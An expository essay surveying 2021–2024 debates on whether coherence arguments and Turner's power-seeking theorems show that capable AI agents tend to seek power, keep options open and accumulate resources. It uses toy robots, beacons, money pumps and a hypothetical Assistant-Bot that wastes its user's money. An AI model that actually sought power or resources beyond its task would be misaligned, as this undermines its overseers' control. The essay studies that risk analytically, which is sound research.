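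In late 2021, Shah repeated his view that coherence arguments need another assumption, such as the existence of a resource that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Turner replied that they are sometimes enough without one, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Shah answered that this was itself an assumption, and not an obviously true one. Turner asked why it counted as an extra assumption, since any coherence argument must already specify what the preferences are about.

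Shah thought they were mostly disagreeing about the word "assumption". He gave the example of someone who argues that a superintelligent AI system will satisfy the axioms, and will therefore pursue convergent instrumental goals. As stated, this is invalid or at least incomplete. Shah broke it into two steps:

- Something implies that the system will be coherent over state-based outcomes.
- Coherence over state-based outcomes implies convergent instrumental goals.

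Shah wrote a question mark in place of the missing "something". Someone who starts with an agent that is coherent over states needs only the second step. But he wanted an argument about AI systems that people might really build, which requires the first step as well.

Turner's theorems support the second step, at least as a tendency in suitable environments. They can't fill in the question mark, because they apply only after someone has decided what the preferences are about. The axioms can't fill it in either, nor can the observation that capable agents avoid waste, as the examples of the twitching creature and the traveller to Paris showed.

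### Dropping the maximizer

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency doesn't depend on optimal choice. The result covers any procedure that takes a parameter and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. The parameter might be a utility function or the reward that developers use in training. It could even be a whole number from 1 to 6, where the robot goes to room A if the number is 1 and to B or C otherwise.

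Turner and Tadepalli's key concept is retargetability, meaning that changing a parameter can redirect the procedure toward different outcomes. In the simplest version, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, X, to another, Y, if a single permutation turns every parameter value that makes X more likely than Y into one that makes Y more likely than X. They prove that if a procedure is retargetable in this sense, at least as many parameter values in every orbit favor Y as favor X.

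A stronger version requires n permutations, each of which turns every value that favors X into an allowed value that favors Y. No two permutations may produce the same value, even from different starting values. The theorem then guarantees that at least n times as many values favor Y as favor X.

At the fork, X contains room A and Y contains rooms B and C, so the two useful permutations swap A with B and A with C. The ranking A, B, C becomes B, A, C or C, B, A. The ranking A, C, B becomes B, C, A or C, A, B. So each ranking that sends a maximizer left yields two that send it right, and all four are different.

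Now consider a robot that always chooses the worst room:

| Ranking, best to worst | A robot that chooses the best room | A robot that chooses the worst room |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Left, to A | Right, to C |
| A, C, B | Left, to A | Right, to B |
| B, A, C | Right, to B | Right, to C |
| B, C, A | Right, to B | Left, to A |
| C, A, B | Right, to C | Right, to B |
| C, B, A | Right, to C | Left, to A |

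The robot that maximizes utility and the robot that minimizes it both turn right in four of the six rankings. Extending the result to minimizers is a modest step, because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. But Turner and Tadepalli also cover decision procedures that don't reliably choose either the best or the worst option.

One is Boltzmann choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a standard amount of randomness, the robot turns right more than 99 percent of the time if B or C is worth 10, and less than 1 percent of the time if A is. Another is satisficing, or choosing at random among options that are good enough. If a room must be worth at least 3, the robot always turns right when A is worth 0, and is otherwise equally likely to turn left or right. No arrangement of the three utilities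 makes left more likely than right. The results also cover an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, and one that picks at random from some top fraction of its options.

The power-seeking theorems cover any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as the larger of two sets of options contains enough copies of the smaller. This weakens Benson-Tilsen and Soares's suggestion that developers could avoid dangerous behavior by not building maximizers, because a system that accepts good enough outcomes may still tend to keep its options open.

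But dropping the assumption of maximization doesn't extend the result to every incoherent agent. Most of the procedures on the list keep the utility function and change only how the agent uses it. The two robots with cyclic preferences that plan ahead have no utility function over rooms. Swapping the rooms turns one cycle into the other, and both robots turn left, so they are not retargetable toward B and C. Even preferences about outcomes don't guarantee the tendency if they are disordered enough.

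### Keeping the outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli's argument also depends on what the agent ranks, which they illustrate with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has five actions. In a situation where the player will die unless it presses "down", a procedure that ranks the five actions and takes the best will choose a different action, and so die, for four fifths of rankings. A procedure that ranks the situations it could eventually reach will usually press "down", since it can reach many more of them alive. The two procedures usually behave in opposite ways, even though both maximize and both can be retargeted.

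The same difference appears when the robot at the fork has no preferences and chooses at random. If it picks a room at random and goes there, it turns right two times in three. If it picks each turn at random, it turns right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. Being outcome-directed therefore involves the ability to steer toward whatever outcome the agent's procedure selects, as well as a kind of preference.

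A defender of instrumental convergence can therefore respond to the suspected circle by replacing the premise that capable agents maximize expected utility. The new premise would be that changing some parameter can redirect a capable system's behavior among outcomes. This premise doesn't mention the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or need a coherence argument to support it, but the parameter still has to range over outcomes. The result also doesn't support the coherence argument's conclusion. Satisficers and random choosers show the same tendency as maximizers, so we couldn't infer from a system's pursuit of options that it maximizes anything.

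Turner and Tadepalli offer a reason to expect retargetability in capable systems. Developers value training methods that can produce agents for many tasks, and such a method can presumably aim at many outcomes. They compare two ways of training agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, a method from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to its reward can redirect it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, probably can be redirected. They speculate that training methods will generally become more retargetable as they improve.

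This partly answers Shah's question mark by looking at how people build AI systems. Its weakness is that it describes the training method rather than the agents the method produces. Developers might be able to use one method to train many different agents, each of which follows rules about its own actions or does only one narrow task. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that a highly capable trained agent may have internal goals that depend on its training reward, but they label this as speculation.

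### Counting goals and weighing them

The theorems count permutations of a goal, but to predict what a system will do, we need to know how likely each goal is. If we are 90 percent sure that developers rewarded the robot for reaching A, with a 5 percent chance each for B and C, we should expect it to turn left. The theorem still holds in this case, because the paper's formal definition of "most" also counts permutations of a probability distribution. Two of the three ways to assign the 90 percent put it on B or C, but that gives us no reason to doubt our information that it belongs on A.

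Turner and colleagues recognize the problem in a footnote, where they say that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, though people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. They add in their discussion that AI designers usually try to write a good reward function, but that avoiding harmful power-seeking may still be hard.

Many permuted reward functions are also goals that nobody would choose. A normal reward in Pac-Man depends on a few features, such as how many dots the player has eaten. Shuffling rewards among all possible final screens would mostly produce functions that give one screen a high score and a nearly identical screen a low one. If we allow only rewards based on a few features, fewer permutations are available. For example, the reward in a strategy game might be a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If all the weights are negative,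 the agent should get rid of its resources, and swapping the weights among the resources won't change that.

The 2022 theorem requires that permuted parameters be allowed, which in principle deals with this. One can list the rewards that developers might plausibly use and check whether the necessary swaps produce rewards that are also on the list. But then the conclusion depends on the list. If every goal on it puts room A first, turning right isn't best for any of them.

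The conclusion that most goals favor keeping options open is therefore only a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how a system got its goals. Thorstad and other philosophers later raised this objection and others.

Turner became more cautious about applying the theorems. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli cites his 2022 argument that reward changes a neural network during training, but the trained network doesn't necessarily try to get reward. He later wrote that the 2019 paper strongly makes the mistake of assuming that it does, and the 2022 paper less so. He also said he had been wrong to dispute a critic's view that studying optimal policies was misguided. He still considered the results informative about systems that choose plans by their consequences, for instance by how many diamonds a plan would produce.

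In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner rejected a related argument that counts the possible ways an AI system could turn out deceptive and infers that deception is likely. That argument is about what training produces, while the power-seeking theorems are about which actions would be optimal under different goals, so the theorems can hold even if that argument fails. But anyone who uses the theorems to forecast the behavior of trained systems must similarly infer a probability from a count.

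### Options are not money

Even if we set aside the problem of weighing goals, the theorems are about options, while a coherence argument needs a resource that an agent can lose. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies accumulate resources when agents care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Turner has said that the theorems don't directly show that money or social influence is useful for most goals, although he expects that power in his formal sense will eventually explain why they are.

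The difference matters because an agent can give up options without losing anything it values. Suppose the robot wants to be in B and lets someone seal the door to C. The landing's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, since only one room is left, but the robot is no worse off because it can still get to B. POWER is an average over many possible goals, and the robot has only one. To call the sealed door a loss, we would need to know that this robot might have some use for C.

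Options also don't add up the way money does. With the same random rewards, one available room gives a POWER of 1/2, two rooms give 2/3, three give 3/4 and four give 4/5. The second room adds 1/6, while the fourth adds only 1/20. An observer couldn't measure what the robot gave up over several decisions by counting rooms, because the value of each room depends on which others are available. And although POWER is a number, the robot can't transfer a chosen amount of it to someone else, as it could with money.

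Money can be connected to options by adding the premise that a customer with $10 can buy everything a customer with $5 can and keep the change. Having $10 then leaves at least as many possibilities open as having $5. This depends on what sellers offer and what the customer can do, and doesn't assume that the customer maximizes expected utility. It would help explain why people and machines with very different goals might want money, but it wouldn't show that every agent has a use for its last dollar.

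What counts as a resource also depends on the surroundings. In the 2021 post on coherent preferences, Turner points out that money would be useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri, but time to live would still be useful. He suggests that goal-directedness arises more naturally from coherence over resources than from coherence over outcomes in general. He also quotes Wentworth's proposal to derive what counts as a resource from how distant parts of the world depend on nearby ones.

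## 2021 to 2022: resources defined without goals, and pressure toward coherence

Wentworth tried to define resources before specifying what agents want. He first made this proposal, which Turner quoted in 2021, in a comment on Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), an informal account of the power-seeking theorems. The comment was part of a review of 2019 posts that the website LessWrong held in the winter of 2020–21.

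Wentworth thought Turner had defined power more or less correctly. But Turner's model treats the whole world as one state with no parts, which makes it hard to say what a resource is, which things an agent controls, or when two agents are competing for the same thing. Wentworth also wanted to know which features of an environment lead agents with different goals to want the same things.

Wentworth's answer is that an agent can control many variables nearby, but only a few of them affect anything far away. In a real-time strategy game, players can build, move and destroy many units and buildings. Over a long game, a few resource counts matter most, because making or destroying anything uses resources. Players who want to control the late game therefore compete for them. The late game's dependence on these counts is a feature of the game's world, and one can describe it without mentioning players.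 Wentworth called it "more fundamental than utility functions" and hoped to derive a coherence theorem from it.

### Ten switches and a tank

Suppose a hut has ten two-way switches that work its lamps, and a tank holding between zero and three units of fuel. A pipe runs from the tank to a beacon on a distant hill. At midnight the beacon takes whatever fuel is left and burns for one hour per unit. The hut can be in 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 arrangements, but there are only four possible outcomes on the hill.

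An observer with a simulation of this world could find the bottleneck by changing one thing at a time, without knowing whether anyone lives in the hut. Changing the fuel always changes how long the beacon burns, and flipping a switch never does.

Wentworth later proved a theorem about such cases, again measuring optimization in bits, as he had for wasteful systems. An optimizer can't apply more bits to a distant target than to its own direct outputs. If all 4,096 arrangements were equally likely at first, someone who fixes every switch and the fuel level applies 12 bits to the hut, but only two of those bits reach the beacon.

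Being a bottleneck isn't enough to make something a resource, however. Wentworth's 2021 post *The Telephone Theorem* considers the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words may get garbled, but if each message is as long as the one before, the length reaches the last player. In general, information survives perfectly only if some exact relationship between each message and the next carries it. Anyone who wants to influence the last player has to do it through the length of the message, but has no reason to prefer longer messages to shorter ones.

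The fuel is similar. A sailor wants the beacon to burn for three hours, and an astronomer wants the hill dark. They will compete to control the tank, but only the sailor wants it full. If they can drain the tank before midnight, more fuel is at least as good for both of them. Someone who starts with three units can then choose zero, one, two or three hours of light, while someone who starts with one unit can choose only zero or one. If nobody can drain the tank, three units are worse for the astronomer than none. So to get the first of money's two useful properties, that more of it is better, we have to assume that an agent can get rid of what it doesn't need.

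### From a bottleneck to coherence

Turner agreed with Wentworth's criticism of his model, with one qualification. Wentworth had written elsewhere that if an agent's goals don't involve nearby things, it cares only about controlling the summary of those things that matters far away. Turner added "if it cares at all". An agent that values every outcome equally doesn't care about the switches or the fuel.

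He also asked what kind of agency Wentworth hoped to derive. Wentworth replied that the bottleneck variables could be the yardstick that coherence theorems need. If many kinds of mind want similar things as means, those things would make a good yardstick. But Wentworth was trying to derive utility from more basic facts, so he had to explain "want similar things" without mentioning wanting. The bottleneck variables let him do this, because an agent that throws away control over those few variables will be worse at controlling "(almost) anything far away".

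That claim is too strong in the hut example. Suppose someone with three units spills one. They can still get zero, one or two hours of light, so the spill hurts them only if they wanted three hours. If each of the four durations is equally likely to be the goal, three quarters of agents lose nothing.

The claim is more accurate when fuel is scarce relative to what agents might do with it. Suppose the pipe leads to ten beacons, each of which needs one unit to burn. There are only three units, and the person in the hut decides which beacons get fuel. The person wants as many beacons as possible to match a particular pattern of lit and dark. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, 56 have at most two lit beacons. Spilling one unit hurts anyone who wants any of the other 968, or about 95 percent. "Almost anything" is then a fair description, if we count each pattern equally. Whether it is fair depends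 on the ratio of fuel to beacons, which the observer can also measure without mentioning agents.

Wentworth had a rough idea of how to get from here to something like utility. An agent makes decisions in several settings that affect each other only through a few shared quantities, called resources. Using them efficiently in one setting leaves the agent as much freedom as possible in the others. Suppose the hut also has a stove that burns fuel from the same tank. If two units warm the hut as well as three do, a keeper who burns three has given up an hour of light for nothing. If burning the last unit in the stove would make the hut a little warmer, but the keeper saves it for the beacon, an observer can infer that the keeper values the hour of light more than the extra warmth.

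This lets the observer compare the keeper's goals on a common scale, as Alice's trades did with apples and oranges. But the inference assumes the keeper cares about both warmth and light. A keeper who doesn't care about the beacon wastes nothing by burning all three units in the stove, even for a tiny gain in warmth.

### Optimization at a distance

So the proposal needs some reason to expect agents to care about the beacon. In 2022, Wentworth suggested thinking of agents as things that optimize at a distance, meaning that they steer parts of the world separated from them by many steps of cause and effect. The distance can be in time as well as space. Someone planning a party acts long before it happens, and a bacterium that swims toward food is steering its own future state.

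Wentworth was trying to solve several problems with describing agents, including how to exclude things like the rock. Another was that a human body constantly bumps into air molecules, and nobody would call each bump an action. He proposed counting as actions only what passes through the bottleneck to distant things. In the hut, flipping a switch would then not be an action relative to the beacon, but draining the tank would.

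He had once doubted that distance could matter, because one can turn any distant goal into a preference about actions. If u(X) is the utility of a distant outcome X, then an action A gets the utility

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the expected utility of the outcome if the agent does A. With a full tank, for example, a sailor who wants three hours of light can rank "leave the tank alone" above "drain some fuel". But the reverse doesn't always work. Suppose someone cares only about having the fourth switch up. Two arrangements that differ only in that switch give exactly the same light on the hill, so no preference about the beacon could explain the choice between them. Wentworth hadn't yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't. In this small world, at least, the definition does exclude something.

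A commenter asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself, and suggested that it might end up controlling distant things anyway to protect the near ones. Wentworth answered that if an agent doesn't care about distant things even as means, he probably doesn't care about that agent, because it will stay in its own part of the universe and mostly not affect him.

He can reasonably choose which agents to study, but his choice is no evidence that a capable AI system will be one of them. His reason for ignoring the others is also incomplete, because a system can have large effects at a distance without aiming at them. A keeper who cares only about being warm this evening may burn all the fuel in the stove, so that the beacon stays dark and ships run aground. The conflict over fuel therefore doesn't require an agent with distant goals.

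The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the future counts as distant. An agent that wants to keep one room warm all winter optimizes at a distance, as does one that wants to settle the galaxy. The restriction excludes agents whose preferences are only about their own present actions, such as one with a rule against touching the tank. These agents were also a problem for the earlier arguments.

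Another commenter objected that real agents are often incompetent. An observer who sees a keeper spill fuel every evening may be unable to tell whether the keeper is clumsy or doesn't care about the beacon, unless the observer already understands how the keeper makes decisions. Wentworth presented the idea as groundwork and said it didn't yet cover whether a system still hits its target when its surroundings change, which is part of what separates people from rocks.

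Wentworth's account removes one possible source of circularity, because it explains fuel's usefulness by the pipe, without assuming that agents maximize expected utility. It still assumes that agents have goals on the other side of the bottleneck. This assumption is part of the definition of optimization at a distance, which gives no support for it.

### Grace's reply to Shah

In March 2021, Katja Grace accepted Shah's point that any behavior is consistent with maximizing some utility function. But she argued that this matters less than people thought, because we want to know which behavior is likely in future AI systems. Learning that a die is weighted toward six doesn't rule out any number, but it should change our bets. Similarly, pressure toward coherence could make some behavior more common even if it makes no behavior impossible.

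Grace argues that a system's preferences can conflict even if its behavior looks coherent. This is a reply to the objection that pressure toward coherence would have nothing to change if every system already counts as coherent.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's trip. Both cars are doing the same thing, but the second couple will probably settle their argument at some point and drive off, so knowing about the conflict helps us predict what their car will do.

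Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which is buying its user a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings, which rules out the classes. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only membership, when ordinary membership would have cost $5. Assistant-Bot treated the classes as worth at least $2 in one decision and gave them up for $1 in another.

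Assistant-Bot may simply like this exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these goals differently each time it compares them, then it is giving away money it would rather keep for the user, and has a reason to change. Grace can fairly measure the loss in money here, without a general theory of resources, because she stipulates that the bot prefers having money to not having it.

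Grace describes three ways that pressure toward coherence could act. An agent may want to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that create agents may favor coherent ones, or coherent agents may do better in competition. She mostly discusses the first and expects the others to work similarly.

### Where would the pressure lead?

Even if systems become more coherent, they might not become more goal-directed. A system could in principle resolve its conflicts by deciding that it wants only a particular series of twitches. Grace thinks this is unlikely, and guesses that a reformed system will usually resemble the old one, with fewer conflicts.

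Her example is a creature that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue balls. Someone could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones, then buy the ball back for ten, leaving the creature with five fewer blue balls. The creature is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. At a fixed price of twelve, it still wants both colors, but nobody can take its blue balls this way, so it will get more of what it wants.

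Grace also argues that conflict wastes effort. A company that changes its chief executive every few weeks may start expanding into textiles under one and abandon the plan under the next. It would get further in some direction by sticking to either policy. She therefore expects coherence to make most systems more goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of acting consistently across situations and accumulating resources.

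The robot at the fork gives some support to this. The version that prefers room A to B, B to C, and C to A turns left if it plans ahead. Now suppose it becomes consistent by reversing one of its three preferences:

| Preference it reverses | New ranking, best to worst | First turn |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Left |
| A over B | B, C, A | Right |
| B over C | C, A, B | Right |

Two of the three smallest reforms make the robot turn right, which keeps two rooms available. If all three reforms are equally likely, the chance that it turns right rises from zero to two in three. But nothing in the robot's preferences makes them equally likely. The result also depends on the robot already caring about rooms. If it cared about its sequence of turns instead, reform would not make it tend to turn right.

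Grace says her hypotheses are only initially plausible, and she doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still violate expected-utility theory in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, though reform might be easier for a machine. She adds that humans may also have faced pressure against coherence, since a social animal can benefit from hypocrisy. If a system has only behavioral tendencies and nothing like preferences, the argument from its own incentives doesn't clearly apply to it.

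### Weak goals and strong goals

In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished two steps that she thought people were conflating: a system with no goals coming to have weak ones, and a system with weak goals coming to pursue them strongly. She thought coherence arguments belonged to the second step. She had read Shah as criticizing an argument that goes all the way from any kind of agent to a strongly goal-directed one.

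On this reading, Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah had denied that coherence alone produces goals, and Grace starts with a system that already has goals. She thinks AI systems with anything like preferences will probably begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. This is a prediction about how people will build the systems, which is where Shah said the evidence would have to come from.

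Richard Ngo wasn't satisfied with the appeal to probability. In his view, people had used expected-utility maximization to explain what they meant by goal-directedness, and Shah had shown that the most straightforward version of it applies to every agent. Ngo thought a better argument that AI systems will probably be maximizers wouldn't help, because the explanation itself was inadequate. Grace moves toward a better explanation by locating coherence in a system's internal preferences, but she admits that it isn't clear what counts as a preference inside a creature whose preferences conflict. Its preferences might be a list of pairwise choices, for instance, or noisy feelings combined with rules about which feelings to act on. Until someone can identify the preferences in a real AI system, it is hard to test whether the system is under pressure to change.

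### A loop in time

Grace's argument suggests how pursuing resources and becoming more coherent could reinforce each other. A system with a weak goal finds that energy helps it pursue that goal. It notices that conflicting plans waste energy, and resolves some of the conflicts. It then pursues its goal more effectively and has more energy to spend on finding the remaining conflicts. Each stage depends on an earlier one, but the argument isn't circular, because the first stage needs only a weak goal and a world in which energy is useful.

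The loop may stop early. Suppose a machine wastes 20 units of energy a day, and an overhaul uses 30 units and halves whatever waste remains. The first overhaul saves 10 units a day, so it recovers the energy it used in three days. The second saves 5 units a day and takes six days to do so, and the third would save 2.5 and take twelve. If the machine will run for only ten more days, a third overhaul would use more energy than it saved, so avoiding waste is a reason to stop after the second and leave some incoherence in place, in this case 5 wasted units a day.

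This calculation also assumes that the machine has a settled preference for more energy. If its incoherence affects that preference, it may have no consistent reason to begin. In a footnote, Grace says it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, and she sets the question aside.

Suppose a trader regards an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2, however many apples and dollars the trader already has. Since $1 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as $2, $1 is as good as $2, and by the same steps $2 is as good as $3. We can tell the trader that a series of trades will lose a dollar, but by the trader's own attitudes, taken together, having a dollar less is no worse. The trader could fix the price at $1, fix it at $2, or become less coherent by adding a third price of $3, and those attitudes don't favor any of these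 options over the others.

The robot at the fork has a similar problem. It could reform its preferences in three ways, which would lead it to rooms A, B and C respectively. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences among the reforms are also cyclic, and whichever reform it considers, it would rather have one of the others.

Real agents don't usually get stuck in this way. Someone who would pay different prices for apples on different days doesn't conclude that all sums of money are equally good, just as someone with two contradictory beliefs doesn't go on to believe everything. People mostly don't draw every conclusion that their inconsistencies imply, and they can use their consistent attitudes to correct the inconsistent ones. If the robot also cares about its battery and sees that indecision is draining it, it has a reason to settle on some ranking of the rooms, although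 not on any particular one. Grace thinks that how a creature corrects itself will depend on its design, and she guesses that in practice incoherent creatures often want to reform.

Grace's other routes don't require the agent to want reform. If Assistant-Bot keeps losing its user a dollar a week, the user or the developer can correct it, using their own preferences to decide what counts as a loss. They may even correct a coherent bot. Grace imagines one that values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the bot then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The bot has no internal conflict, but together they have paid too much, so the owner has a reason to change it. This kind of pressure moves a system toward whatever its makers want, which may be more money or a system that asks before buying anything.

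## 2023 to 2024: does avoiding waste imply expected-utility maximization?

Suppose that every capable agent values some resource, such as money, and never ends up with less of it without gaining something in return. Writers on AI safety had mostly assumed that such agents must then maximize expected utility, and they cited theorems that they took to prove it. In early 2023 Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist.

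He denies that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. He doesn't address whether such situations ever come up.

### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley went through the results that people usually cite:

| Result | What it establishes | Is it about losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected-utility formula | No |
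| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Yes, but they constrain only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

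Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. But it assumes completeness and transitivity, two of the four axioms the coherence argument was meant to establish, so it can't persuade someone who doubts them. According to Thornley, Shah agrees that the theorem needs these assumptions but considers it harmless to leave them unstated. Thornley thinks the omission matters because the assumptions contain a large part of the conclusion.

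Several commenters disliked Thornley's title because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is clearly a theorem and related to coherence. He told them to use the label however they liked, but a looser definition of "coherence theorem" doesn't make the premise true.

### The egg, the album and the dollar

An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second attitude a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

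Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus one dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between each of these and B. It starts with the egg. A dealer offers to trade the album for the egg, then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both and end up with the egg and one dollar less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

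But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept the second swap. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg, so it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, and it keeps the album. It loses nothing, and it still has no preference between the egg and the album.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up the egg and then faces two options, one of which the policy forbids because it is worse than the egg. Taking the other option would go against the agent's preferences only if that option were worse than the forbidden one. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than the egg, and an agent that foresaw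 this would have kept the egg.

A commenter found a flaw in the policy's wording. An agent might turn down a certain $5 for a coin flip that pays $4 or $20, get the $4, and then be offered $4.50 in exchange for it. The policy as first stated forbids accepting, because $4.50 is worse than the $5 the agent turned down earlier. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier option was turned down.

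Other commenters thought that the policy in effect completes the agent's preferences. They are partly right. After turning down the egg for the album, the agent acts as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. But if offered the egg or the album plus a dollar, it could still choose either. Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though that might take a very long time or never happen.

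One could also call this agent a maximizer by defining its utility function over its whole history of offers and refusals. Every agent is a maximizer in that sense, as the example of the twitching creature showed, so the conclusion would no longer be informative.

### Must an agent ignore what it has turned down?

The policy makes present choices depend on past ones, but Gustafsson holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this view, taking A− over B is never irrational in itself, even for an agent that once had A. Since the two swaps together are irrational, the mistake must lie in the first, so a rational agent must keep A whenever the alternative is a choice between A− and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a pump in which the agent's preferences do compel the loss.

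Thornley replies that Gustafsson's principle is about what is rational, whereas anyone forecasting the behavior of AI systems has to assume that advanced systems will in fact disregard options they turned down. An agent that follows the policy doesn't disregard them, and it has a good reason not to, since the policy stops it losing money. This seems right. The requirement to disregard those options is also odd, as a commenter pointed out, because an agent that reaches the choice between A− and B can simply take B.

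The idea of letting earlier plans bind later choices is older than this dispute. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) treats a decision-maker as a series of selves who cooperate over time. It proposes procedures that let agents who depart from expected utility avoid money pumps and other dominated strategies with a manageable amount of computation. Remembering past offers takes memory, and one commenter asked whether an agent might have a better use for that memory. The answer depends on the machine and the trades, so this objection can't support a general theorem.

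### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky offered in the comments to supply the missing theorem. For transitivity, he would run the usual money pump on circular preferences. For completeness, he would find two goods the agent had no preference between and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump, expecting the agent not to object. He would then add the complete class theorem to get the result that Thornley said didn't exist.

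Thornley replied that this pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which doesn't establish transitivity, and that an agent with his policy would object to the swaps. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't look like a maximizer and isn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete, and that his agent with the egg and the album could be arbitrarily powerful.

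One possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all possible agents, so Thornley wins this exchange. Yudkowsky's request matters more for forecasting, because a description of three preferences doesn't tell us whether anyone's training methods would produce a system that has them. Another commenter suggested that maximizers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so people trying to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. Thornley said this could well be right, but he was disputing the idea that a powerful agent that starts out with gaps in its preferences will close them to avoid being exploited.

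The case for transitivity is slightly stronger than the case for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. It might pick C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A. It would then be two pennies poorer than if it had picked A at once. If the agent knows the trades in advance, it can foresee these payments and will pick A. Thornley conceded that such foreknowledge may be too much to assume of real AI systems, and that without it we may have some reason to expect transitive preferences.

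### A contract about pizza

Wentworth had agreed that incomplete preferences were safe. In 2019 he described a system with such preferences as a committee of maximizers, each able to veto a trade. Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him that the committee would do better if its members signed a contract. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

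| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Under the contract, each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, and the only net change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni.

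Suppose that without a contract David and John get mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 40 percent and pepperoni 30 percent, and that the contract changes these odds to 20, 40 and 40 percent. David's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and John's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, and that a system with no such incentive is already a utility maximizer.

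Thornley blamed the veto, because a committee whose members veto every immediate loss without considering later trades will miss gains that take two trades. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* he proposed the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If it can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, it won't settle for mushroom, even without a contract.

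An agent that can't foresee the later trade may miss the pepperoni. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent doesn't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer who looks ahead on the agent's behalf might complete its preferences, but this doesn't show that the agent has a reason to complete them itself.

Even then, completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must pick A or B. Half the time, picking B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, picking A would have led to an improved B. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This equals 0.5 for any p, so a designer gains nothing by fixing p at 0 or 1.

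### When chance decides which trades come

Wentworth objected that small, fully known decision trees are a poor model of the world, because an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Others extended this objection, arguing that with enough chance events, an agent must complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy.

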